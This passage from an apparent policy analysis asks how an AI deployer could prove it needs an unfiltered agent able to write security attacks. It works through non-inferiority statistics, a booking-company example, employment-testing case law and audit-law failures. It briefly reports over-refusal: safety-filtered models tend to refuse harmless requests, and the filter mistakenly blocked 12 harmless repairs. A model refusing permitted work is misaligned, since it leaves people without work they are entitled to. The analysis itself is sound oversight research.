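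Poor scoring can hide a real difference between agents. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. If an agent could pass 38% of the booking company's tasks by doing nothing, a real loss of 8 points would look like a loss of about 5. The company can check for this by scoring an agent that does nothing.

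To support a claim of need, content evidence must also establish that the capability meets the Guidelines' standard of a necessary prerequisite. Records showing that engineers often write attacks would not be enough if the engineers could have confirmed the repair another way.

Criterion-related evidence would show that success in the study predicts success in practice. Coston and colleagues suggest starting with what one would ask an oracle that knows the future. The booking company would ask whether anyone will exploit the same flaw in the next year. It records only whether a repair passed its tests and whether the bug came back, so it could follow the repairs for six months and count how many each agent's engineers had to reopen. Speed would be a poor substitute for this count, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of guidelines from 2026,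 warns against choosing outcomes because they are easy to score.

If an AI model scores the repairs, people need to check its scores. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine governments and the European Union, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Caban proposes that scores used to approve a deployment come from raters whose chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation in Caban's survey, 26 reported no such figure.

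Construct evidence would show that the gap between the agents comes from attack-writing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give a reason not to assume this. They ranked 53 models on benchmarks for different abilities. If the benchmarks measured separate abilities, two reasoning tests should have ranked the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, but often they did not. How a benchmark was scored, such as by multiple choice or by an AI judge, predicted agreement between rankings better than the ability it was meant to measure.

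The company could include control tasks that attack-writing cannot help with, such as updating a library. If the filtered agent is worse at those too, something other than the loss of attack-writing explains at least part of the gap. One likely explanation is excessive caution, since Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

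Testers also need to make a serious effort to draw out what each agent can do. The international network points out that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, including the assumption that testers have drawn out a model's full abilities. Too little effort in a safety test makes a model look safer than it is, while too little effort with the filtered agent in a need study makes the risky capability look necessary.

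### How to show that an alternative is good enough

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that two agents differ. If it finds none, the agents may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with human experts at working out how software functions, states that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same."

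Researchers can use a *non-inferiority test* instead. These tests are common in medicine, where a cheaper or gentler new treatment may be worth having even if it works slightly less well. Before the study, researchers set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they are willing to accept. The test assumes that the new treatment is worse by at least that much unless the data rule this out.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses the CAP-IT trial as an example. The trial tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, with a non-inferiority margin of 8 percentage points. The main result was a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Since the whole interval was below 8, the researchers accepted the gentler treatment as non-inferior.

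For the booking company, the filtered agent is the gentler treatment. If *p* is the share of tasks the unfiltered agent completes, *q* is the share the filtered agent completes, and each agent attempts *n* different tasks, then:

95% interval for the loss = (*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *n*)

If the whole interval is below the margin, the filtered agent is good enough, and the company does not need the capability for its work as a whole. If the whole interval is above the margin, the filtered agent's loss in performance is too large, and the company has shown need, provided that attack-writing explains the loss. If the margin falls inside the interval, the study is inconclusive.

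No calculation can supply the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses this test to compare AI methods, sets it before anyone sees the data, as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. It recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. A hospital might tolerate a loss of 1 point where the booking company would tolerate 5.

### The booking company's results

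Suppose the company sets its margin at 5 percentage points and assigns incoming tasks to the two agents at random. The unfiltered agent completes 82% of its tasks and the filtered agent completes 80%.

| Tasks for each agent | Observed loss | 95% interval for the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 2 points | −0.4 to 4.4 points | Not needed overall |

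With 1,000 tasks each, the filtered agent might be slightly better than the unfiltered one or worse by more than the company can accept. If the company stopped there, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. With 2,000 tasks each, the data rule out a loss of 5 points.

The company also has to choose its confidence level in advance. With a 90% interval, as in the antibiotic trial, the first 1,000 tasks would have given a range from −0.9 to 4.9 points, and the filtered agent would have passed.

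Repeated runs of the same few tasks cannot replace a larger sample of tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) describes a comparison with 90 pairs of runs from only 15 tasks. In four of the six versions tested, the new system failed a non-inferiority test only because the interval was too wide, which is not evidence that it was worse. Two versions with the same configuration gave opposite results, a loss of 0.133 and a gain of 0.133 on the paper's scoring scale.

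NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have given a different result. The booking company cares about next year's repairs, so it needs the second estimate, with its wider interval.

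#### Giving both agents the same tasks

The company can learn more from fewer tasks if both agents attempt each one. It could do this by replaying old repairs in a test copy of its software. Suppose it replays 1,000:

| | Filtered agent completes the task | Filtered agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered agent completes the task | 770 | 50 |
| Unfiltered agent fails | 30 | 150 |

The success rates are still 82% and 80%, but chance now affects the comparison only through the 80 tasks on which the agents differ. If *b* is the number that only the unfiltered agent completes and *c* is the number that only the filtered agent completes, then:

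95% interval for the loss = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

This gives a loss of 0.3 to 3.7 points, so testing the agents on the same 1,000 tasks rules out a 5-point loss. Testing each agent on a separate set of 1,000 tasks could not rule it out.

The interval also excludes zero, so the unfiltered agent is better. An ordinary significance test would therefore support the company's case, but a non-inferiority test goes against it because the company had already decided that a difference this small was acceptable.

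The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If a dozen bugs come from one faulty library, an agent that can fix one can probably fix them all, so the company learns less from them than it would from a dozen unrelated bugs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the test for data grouped in this way.

### A rare task that changes the answer

An average can hide a type of task on which the filtered agent always fails. The company's engineers therefore read the 80 tasks on which the agents differed and rerun each one.

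| Reason for the difference | Only the unfiltered agent completed it | Only the filtered agent completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the repair took a working attack | 9 | 0 |
| The filter blocked harmless work by mistake | 12 | 0 |
| No consistent reason; the result changed on a second run | 29 | 30 |

The nine tasks in the first row all involve the same kind of flaw. A customer can spend a gift voucher several times by sending several bookings at almost the same instant. Each booking looks legitimate by itself, so an engineer can't test the repair by checking that the program rejects a bad input. Someone has to send a precisely timed burst of bookings and see whether the voucher still works more than once. The filter correctly classifies that burst as an attack.

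The sample contained ten such repairs. The unfiltered agent completed nine and the filtered agent completed none. These repairs make up only 1% of the work, so they account for 0.9 points of the 2-point loss. But a single failure could cost the company a great deal of money. SEPTA made a similar argument, that a rare emergency run could matter more than months of ordinary patrols.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and anyone who checks enough types of task will find one on which an agent did badly by chance. *Humans vs. Machines* deals with this by treating its 18 comparisons as a group and requiring stronger evidence from each. The booking company has two other protections. It named voucher repairs in step 2, before it saw any results, and it can test the agents on older examples. Suppose it finds 30 more, and the unfiltered agent completes 27 of them while the filtered agent again completes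 none.

The company now has three options:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed out of 1,000 | Voucher repairs completed out of 10 | Tasks given to an agent that can write attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered agent for everything | 820 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Filtered agent for everything | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfiltered agent for voucher repairs only | 809 | 9 | 10 |

Judged by its overall average, the company did not need an agent that can write attacks, but looking at voucher repairs separately shows that it needs one for that 1% of its work. Sending those repairs to the unfiltered agent and everything else to the filtered one reduces the loss from 2 points to 1.1 and keeps the risky capability out of 99% of tasks.

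The comparison is still incomplete, because a penetration-testing firm might be able to check the voucher repairs at a reasonable price. If so, the company does not need the unfiltered agent even for those. If not, it still needs a safety case for the ten tasks, which it might base on running the agent in a test copy disconnected from outside networks.

The 12 mistaken blocks are not evidence that the capability is needed, because none of those repairs required an attack. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers can detect such problems only by examining individual test items. If the company had published only the two success rates, nobody could have distinguished the voucher repairs from the filter's mistakes.

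### What a study would cost

Nobody appears to have published the cost of a study like this, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose setting up each task and a way to score it takes $30 of an engineer's time, and running an agent on it once costs $2.

| Design | Set-up | Runs | Total | Chance of a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate tasks for each agent | $120,000 | $8,000 | $128,000 | 68% |
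| 700 tasks shared by both agents | $21,000 | $2,800 | $23,800 | 80% |

The last column shows how often each design would rule out a 5-point loss if the true loss were 2 points. Testing both agents on the same tasks makes the study much cheaper and more likely to succeed, as long as their results usually match. The estimate assumes that their results differ on 8% of tasks, as in the replay.

The $24,000 is much less than the cost of employing an engineer for a year, but it could be more than a small firm spends on its agent. A very small study would be of little use, because with 50 shared tasks and the same pattern of results, the interval would run from about −6 to 10 points.

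Truong and colleagues show that a small organisation can at least describe its work cheaply. Nine of the social workers helped, mainly by correcting a template that set out who uses the chatbot, for what and in which situations. An AI model then used the template to write 100 test prompts. The social workers received $30 or $60 per session. This came to $540 in total, not counting the researchers' time. Six of the social workers compared these prompts with those from the simpler method, and five preferred the ones written from the template.

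But the prompts covered less than a quarter of the template's possible combinations of people, events and interpretations. The simpler method missed an idea from their training that the social workers often used. A company that relied on an AI model to invent its test tasks could miss its voucher repairs in the same way.

### Who could run it for small deployers

The developer is the obvious candidate to run the evaluation, because it has both versions of the agent and could spread the cost over thousands of customers. But it also has an interest in the result, since it may earn more from the unfiltered version or want to show that its filter does no harm. An outside evaluator would be more credible. The international network wrote its guidance for such evaluators, though the guidance mainly covers automated tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing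 agents.

NIST has published two drafts that could help deployers run their own studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces one of them, meant for deployers as well as developers, and suggests that automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the other draft, presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

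NIST is unlikely to run the study itself, since it says in its FAQ that it does not conduct product testing or choose which systems to test. But it runs shared evaluations, whose common tasks and scoring reduce the work for each participant. In July 2026 it announced a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers have not seen. The first three tasks involve image analysis, but a similar programme for software maintenance would suit small deployers.

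The most practical arrangement is probably a shared study that reports results separately for each type of task. An industry association could pay for it, an outside evaluator could run it, and member companies could contribute past repairs. A small booking company would then only have to show that its own tasks match those in the study and try a few dozen of its own repairs as a check. The 1978 Guidelines require a similar match from an employer that borrows someone else's validation study. A company with no voucher system could not rely on the study's result for voucher repairs.

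A shared study would also be easier to keep up to date. Lee and colleagues point out that the company behind a model may change it in ways the deployer can't control or may not even know about. An update to the filter could let the filtered agent test voucher repairs safely, or stop it from doing work it used to do well. Someone would have to rerun the tasks after each major update, and few small companies could afford to do that alone.

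## How do such showings get gamed, and what makes that harder?

The booking company's study did not support using the unfiltered agent for 99% of its work. The company had set its margin in advance, drawn a fair sample of tasks and analyzed voucher repairs separately. A company that wanted the unfiltered agent for everything could have made those choices differently and produced a report that looked just as scientific.

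A company could commit fraud by inventing repairs or deleting records of the ones that the filtered agent completed. But the best-documented failures in employment testing mostly involve no proven lie. People worked in a hurry, measured whatever was convenient or believed what suited them. Penalties have little effect on an engineer who sincerely thinks the unfiltered agent is indispensable. Careful study design can correct for that engineer's bias, but it can't stop someone from making up the data.

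### Studies made for the dispute

The paper mill in *Albemarle* began using the Wonderlic, a test of verbal ability, in 1963. It took the national norm of 18 as its cutoff without checking whether the test predicted good work at the mill. It also used the Beta, a test of nonverbal intelligence. Four months before the 1971 trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to validate both tests.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a psychologist spent half a day at the company's mill and designed a study. Plant officials ran it without his supervision, comparing the test scores of 105 workers in ten job groups with supervisors' rankings. The trial judge accepted the results, but the Supreme Court did not.

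The correlations were inconsistent. Beta scores were significantly related to the rankings in only three of eight job groups. The Wonderlic has two supposedly interchangeable forms, yet in four of the groups one form predicted the rankings and the other did not. The mill required applicants to pass both the Beta and the Wonderlic, but the two together predicted the rankings in only two groups. Because nobody had analysed the skills each job required, the mill could not extend a good result from one job to another.

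The rankings were also too vague to interpret. Each group included workers from several jobs, and supervisors had to decide which of two workers "did a better job" in their respective positions. One supervisor might have been thinking of speed and another of reliability.

The study also covered the wrong workers. Most held jobs near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, while new workers might start near the bottom. High scores among the best senior workers were not evidence that a beginner needed the same scores. Some senior workers had scored as low as 8 on the Wonderlic, ten points below the cutoff for applicants. All 105 workers in the study were experienced and only four were Black, whereas applicants were younger, mostly new to the work and often not white.

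In a footnote, the Court warned judges to examine "with great care" any study that an interested party closely controls during a lawsuit, but it did not accuse anyone of cheating. The supervisors ranked the workers without knowing their test scores, which is good practice, and a rigged study would probably have produced better results.

The booking company could make similar mistakes if it bought the unfiltered agent in January and began its study in October, after a regulator asked for one. It might ask its engineers which agent "did a better job" and test only its hardest security repairs. By October, the engineers would have spent nine months learning to work with the unfiltered agent and no time with the other.

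*Pre-registration* makes this harder. Before seeing results, the company would file a plan with an outside body, naming the tasks, the margin and the main measure of success. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this works. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatments from before and after 2000, around when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance. Of 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same period, and better standard care may have left less room for improvement. Still, so large a fall suggests that some of the earlier researchers had chosen favorable outcomes after seeing the data.

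A company could run a private trial and then register only the version that worked. The developer can help detect this, because it knows when each customer first used the unfiltered agent. A plan filed after that date deserves less trust.

The plan also creates a record. The mill claimed to have validated the Beta test when it introduced it, but it had written nothing down and its officials remembered only the outlines, so the Court gave the claim no weight.

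### Results that never appear

A company that sells hiring tests has an obvious reason to leave weak results out of its manuals. In 2006 Michael McDaniel, Hannah Rothstein and Deborah Whetzel checked the validity data of four test vendors for missing results, using a method called trim and fill. The results of small studies scatter widely around the true correlation, so if a vendor reports everything, they should fall below the average about as often as above it. If low results are missing, the method estimates how many and recalculates the average. The researchers found signs of missing results for some of the vendors. These signs don't prove that anyone hid results, because real differences between jobs can also produce a lopsided pattern.

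Publishing only the favorable studies can make a test look much more predictive than it is. Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.10 with job performance, and a vendor runs 20 studies of 63 workers each. In a study that size, a correlation must be about 0.25 or higher to be statistically significant, and about two of the 20 studies will find one. If the vendor publishes only those two, the test will look to customers at least two and a half times as predictive as it is.

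Academic research on organisations may suffer less from this problem. In *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis*, Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues (2012) compared 1,002 correlations from published articles with 1,224 from doctoral dissertations and found almost identical averages, 0.2270 and 0.2279. But most correlations in an article's tables are background figures that nobody has a strong reason to hide, and doctoral students are not selling a test. The finding is therefore less reassuring about the headline results that vendors or deployers report.

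AI developers have already reported results selectively. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The site's rules let a developer test several versions and keep the weaker scores private.

The booking company could get a similar benefit from small samples. Suppose the filtered agent's true loss is 2 percentage points, and the company runs ten comparisons with 100 separate tasks for each agent. On average, the comparison least favourable to the filtered agent will show a loss of about 10.5 points, more than twice the company's 5-point margin. The 95% interval for that loss would run from about −0.4 to 21.4 points, so anyone who saw it would know the study was inconclusive. The company would gain most by publishing the two success rates without the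 interval.

Registration prevents this only if someone checks that the results of every registered study are published. The developer's records can also help, since a developer that ran ten comparisons would have a set of runs for each.

### Requirements that grow in the telling

People also exaggerate what their work requires, often without meaning to. In *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis*, Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues (2004) analysed 431 survey responses from clerical workers at a large US public organisation. About half of the workers, chosen at random, received a list of tasks, such as maintaining appointment calendars. The others received the same list with "ability to" in front of each item. Both groups marked the items that were part of their job.

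Both lists described the same work, but workers given the list of abilities marked more items than workers given the list of tasks in 11 of the 12 areas of the job. The survey also contained 14 made-up items that nobody should have marked, such as "matrix files and court records for archiving purposes". On average, workers marked 1.0 of these when they appeared as tasks and 2.0 when they appeared as abilities.

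Morgeson and colleagues attribute the difference to self-presentation, the wish to make oneself and one's work look good. Abilities sound more impressive than tasks and are harder for others to check. The researchers also surveyed 36 supervisors and 12 trained job analysts, who were describing other people's work. This group showed no overall tendency to mark more abilities than tasks, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and their survey did not include the made-up items.

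The inflation would have been easy to miss because workers tended to rate the extra abilities low, which pulled the average down. An analyst who looked only at average ratings might have concluded that the workers were being modest.

The booking company should therefore ask its engineers how many working attacks they wrote last month, rather than how important it is to be able to write them. Repair records would be better still, especially if someone outside the team counted them. Including a few made-up items, such as the ability to reprogram satellites, would help identify unreliable answers. An engineer who says the booking service needs that ability is probably unreliable about attack-writing too.

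#### Stated uses that cover too much

An employer can also define a job so broadly that some part of it is bound to need the tested ability. Illinois Bell, a telephone company, required a general test of verbal and quantitative ability from outside applicants for all its first-level management jobs. In 1988 Carmelo Melendez applied for one of these jobs, which mainly involved dealing with the local Latino community in two languages. He had a degree and passed the company's leadership interview, but he failed the test and sued. Bryant and Siegel, who worked on his side of the case, report in *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures* (2010) that Melendez saw no connection between the test and the job.

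A deployer could do the same by stating its use as "security engineering" or "protecting our customers". Almost any cyber capability will be needed for some task under headings that broad. The remedy is to grant the capability only for specific tasks, such as the booking company's voucher repairs.

### Choosing the measure that fits

Illinois Bell relied on two studies by its parent company, AT&T, that compared hiring-test scores with supervisors' ratings. The first used 13 ratings and the second used 15, for qualities such as decision-making and written communication. Bryant and Siegel counted more than a thousand significance tests in AT&T's report. At the usual 5% level, about 50 in every thousand would come out significant by chance even if the hiring test predicted nothing.

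In the second study, only one of the 15 correlations for Latino employees was significant. Illinois Bell's expert replied that 14 of the 15 were positive. Fifteen coin tosses would produce at least 14 heads only about once in 2,000 attempts, so he concluded that the test must be valid. But coin tosses are independent, and ratings often aren't, because a supervisor who thinks well of someone tends to give high marks for everything. Bryant and Siegel reanalysed the ratings and found that all 15 effectively measured one thing, so the 14 positive correlations were little better evidence than a single one.

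Bryant and Siegel overstate their case when they conclude that the test did no better than chance for Latinos. The test was a weak predictor of overall performance for both white and Latino employees, with a correlation of 0.14 in each group. The correlation was statistically significant for the 147 white employees but not for the 57 Latino employees, because the Latino sample was smaller. Melendez won, and the appeals court agreed that the company's business needs did not justify the test's discriminatory effect.

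At trial, Illinois Bell's lawyers also tried to rely on only the ratings that helped their case. Under the 1978 Guidelines, a test is unfair if a group's lower scores are not matched by lower results on "a measure of job performance". White employees had significantly better ratings than Latino employees on only three of the 15 measures. The lawyers suggested in their questions that three were enough, because the Guidelines refer to only "a measure", but the judge struck out the questions.

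The booking company could choose from many measures, such as speed, cost, reopened bugs and engineers' satisfaction. If it tracked 12 independent measures and the agents were equally good on all of them, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% threshold would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Choosing one main measure in advance avoids the problem. Dividing the threshold by the number of measures also brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

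Some measures of success are convenient because almost any test predicts them. In *Washington v. Davis*, a 1976 case about police recruits, the trial court accepted a written test because its scores predicted success in training, although four times as many Black as white applicants failed it. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, a set of course notes, notes that the court did not consider success on the job. Chicago's work samples for paramedics had a similar weakness, and so would a study that used one security benchmark to predict another.

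#### Differences that come from the mix

Combining unlike groups can create a misleading correlation. In AT&T's first study, test scores correlated at 0.38 with ratings of fact-finding across all the managers, but at only 0.29 among white managers and 0.24 among Black managers. If one group has lower test scores and also receives lower ratings, perhaps because supervisors are prejudiced, combining the groups makes the test look more predictive than it is within either group.

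A similar error could make the unfiltered agent look much better than it is, for example if the booking company's engineers gave it mostly routine updates and gave the filtered agent many of the difficult repairs.

| Agent | Routine updates completed | Difficult repairs completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 86% |
| Filtered | 450 of 500 (90%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 70% |

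The agents are equally good at both kinds of task, yet the unfiltered one appears to be 16 points better. This can happen even if the engineers didn't intend it. Assigning tasks at random prevents it, and reporting results separately for each kind of task would reveal it.

### A weak opponent

A careless test of the filtered agent can make the risky capability look necessary. This may happen by accident, because engineers who use the unfiltered agent every day will have adapted their instructions to suit it.

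Researchers promoting a new method often make the mistake of comparing it with a weak version of the old one. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning outperformed standard methods for solving equations about fluids, and judged that 60 had made this mistake. A deployer would have the same incentive to make its preferred method look better, and probably less expertise.

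The company could spend equal time preparing each agent and record what it tried. A better safeguard is to have the alternative prepared by someone who wants it to succeed. Rejected applicants have a similar role under Title VII. In *Albemarle*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that if they found a suitable alternative to the employer's test, that would be evidence that the employer was using the test as a pretext for discrimination.

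For AI, the natural challenger is a company that sells a restricted alternative, because it knows how to get good work from its own agent and would gain a customer by succeeding. An outside offer made a difference under the Montreal Protocol, where Britain withdrew all six of its halon applications after a group of users made recycled halon available.

Rivals exaggerate too, so their agents should have to attempt tasks they haven't seen before. The booking company would also have good reason not to show its code to a competitor's engineers, because the code might contain unpatched security holes. An independent tester could run the rival's agent and report only the results.

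### Evidence from somebody else's work

The mill in *Albemarle* required its tests for jobs its psychologist had never studied. Under the guidelines the Court applied, an employer could do this only if the studied and unstudied jobs had "no significant differences".

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, is more permissive. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates have needed a yearly audit of how people of each sex and race fare. The audit can combine data from several employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers that used one vendor's tools posted many identical figures, probably because they were reporting the same analysis.

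Pooling is reasonable when a small employer has too little data. But employers set their own pass marks, so software that treats groups similarly at one company may not do so at another. The booking company's filtered agent might likewise perform well across an industry but fail on voucher repairs. A deployer that relies on a shared study should have to state how much of the evidence comes from its own work and report those results separately.

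### Compliance on paper

A company can also satisfy a rule without changing what the rule was meant to change. *Working Law* (2019), the University of Oxford's summary of a lecture by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes her research on how employers responded to civil rights law. She argues that legal rules are often ambiguous, so managers and personnel professionals interpret them in ways that suit the business. They adopt policies and procedures that symbolise compliance but do little for women and minority workers. As these become common, lawyers and judges begin to treat them as signs that an employer obeys the law.

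*When organizations rule* (by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) calls this process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that a law regulates help determine what counts as obeying it. Its examples include grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman looked for the effect on case outcomes in a representative sample of federal judges' opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers did much better when judges inferred from the existence of such procedures, without examining them, that no discrimination had occurred. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since employers with good procedures may discriminate less. But judges can't tell which employers those are without checking whether the procedures work.

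A showing of need could easily be gamed in the same way. Consultants might sell a standard form on which every deployer declares that it has considered restricted alternatives and found them inadequate. After a few years, regulators might accept a completed form as proof of need.

#### New York's audit law

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of each audit of their hiring software and to tell candidates they are using it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from only 13.

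The investigators could not say how many of the employers for which they found no audit had broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

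The penalties also give employers a reason to stay silent. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination suit can cost much more. An employer that suspects a problem may prefer not to measure it, or not to publish the result.

Many of the audits that did appear contained little useful evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records of real candidates. In some cases the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results may have been unrelated to how the software treated people.

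In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios between groups' selection rates could fall below the four-fifths line if all the candidates with missing data belonged to whichever group was being examined. If those candidates resembled the known ones, 28% would fall below it. One auditor described tools as having "passed" even though it lacked this information for the vast majority of candidates.

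Gerchick and colleagues conclude that only a small part of what they found looks like a breach of the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same set. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including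 demonstrations of the software where appropriate. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

#### What New York's experience suggests

A deployer should not be able to decide whether it has to show need. The developer knows which customers have an unfiltered agent, so a regulator could ask the developer for a list of those customers and check that each has filed a study.

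The studies should also be easy to find and compare. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for New York's audits and found that some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard format and a requirement to keep earlier versions. For AI, the public version would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

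Outside testers are less useful when they depend on the company they test. New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still hires and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator or industry association could collect fees from deployers and assign testers in the same way.

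### When the use changes after approval

A well-designed study can justify access that the deployer later uses for something else. Suppose the booking company is allowed to use its unfiltered agent for voucher repairs, which make up about ten in every thousand tasks. When the filtered agent blocks an urgent repair, an engineer switches to the unfiltered one. It works, and within a few months the engineers are using it for everything. The study no longer describes how the company uses the agent, even though nobody has lied.

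Usage logs would show the change. A log could record when the unfiltered agent ran, which type of task it worked on, who approved the switch and whether it wrote an attack. If the unfiltered agent handled 60 of 1,000 tasks instead of 10, the company would have to explain why.

The developer should keep the log where possible, because the deployer has a reason to describe every task as a voucher repair. An outsider could compare a random sample of entries with the changes to the code. This is much harder when a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since the developer never sees the work. In either case, the logs would contain information about unrepaired flaws, so few people should have access to them.

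People may also respond to logging by changing behaviour that the log doesn't record. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that after the United States required truck drivers to log their hours electronically, more drivers obeyed the limits on working time. But accidents did not fall, and drivers at small firms committed more offences such as speeding, perhaps to make up for lost time. An engineer under similar pressure might save an attack from an approved session and use it elsewhere, without anything unusual appearing in the log.

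Expiry dates deal with slower changes, such as a better filter or a new voucher system that no longer needs the same tests. New York's audits are valid for one year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 replacement for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the software, or posted the new audit where the researchers couldn't find it. Some of the new reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones.

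An expiry date for an AI capability could be easier to enforce. If the developer runs the model, it can switch the company back to the filtered agent the day permission ends. The company would then have a strong reason to renew on time, which New York's employers lack. Renewal should require recent tasks and the current filtered agent, or the company could resubmit the same study every year. For voucher repairs, a few dozen new examples might be enough.

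### Catching a liar

None of these measures would reliably stop a company that invents its data. It could register a sensible plan, fabricate the results and label its logs to match them. An assigned tester would make this difficult, but testing every deployer would be expensive.

A cheaper approach is to repeat a random sample of studies and penalise companies that made up their results. In an earlier example, the unfiltered agent was worth $10,000 a year more to the booking company than the filtered one. If a regulator repeats one study in 20 each year and always detects fabrication, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable. If it detects only half of the fabrications it checks, the penalty has to exceed $400,000.

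Penalties that large would be unfair to a company that had made an honest mistake, and fear of them might discourage small deployers from applying at all. The regulator should therefore have to prove deliberate deception before imposing one. It could still reject a bad study without such proof. In *Albemarle*, the Court rejected the mill's study because it was badly designed, without deciding whether anyone had meant to mislead.

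## Who should have to prove need, and how firmly?

Besides rejecting badly designed studies, a regulator has to decide what a good study must show, how sure it must be before approving a capability, and who loses if the evidence leaves it unsure. These choices are independent. For example, a regulator could demand overwhelming proof of a weak claim, such as that attack-writing is sometimes convenient, or accept modest proof of the much stronger claim that no other method would do.

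### From a plausible link to strict necessity

Courts and regulators have used at least four standards of need. Each standard in the table is stricter than the one above it, and the last two columns show how it applies to the booking company.

| Standard | What the deployer has to prove | Where a similar standard appears | Met for all maintenance? | Met for voucher repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
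| Plausible link | The capability could help with the stated use. | The Justice Department's 2026 opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrated link | Systems with the capability do the work better. | *Albemarle* | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum necessary | Systems without it fall below an acceptable level. | *Lanning* (1999) | No | Yes |
| Strict necessity | No workable alternative of any kind exists. | *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* | No | Only if nobody else can check them at a workable price |

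The two weaker standards would screen out almost nobody. One engineer's testimony can establish a plausible link, and almost any strong agent would pass a correlational study. Even a fair comparison would demonstrate a link if the agent with the capability did only slightly better, as the booking company's agent did.

Under the minimum-necessary standard, the company would get the capability for voucher repairs only.

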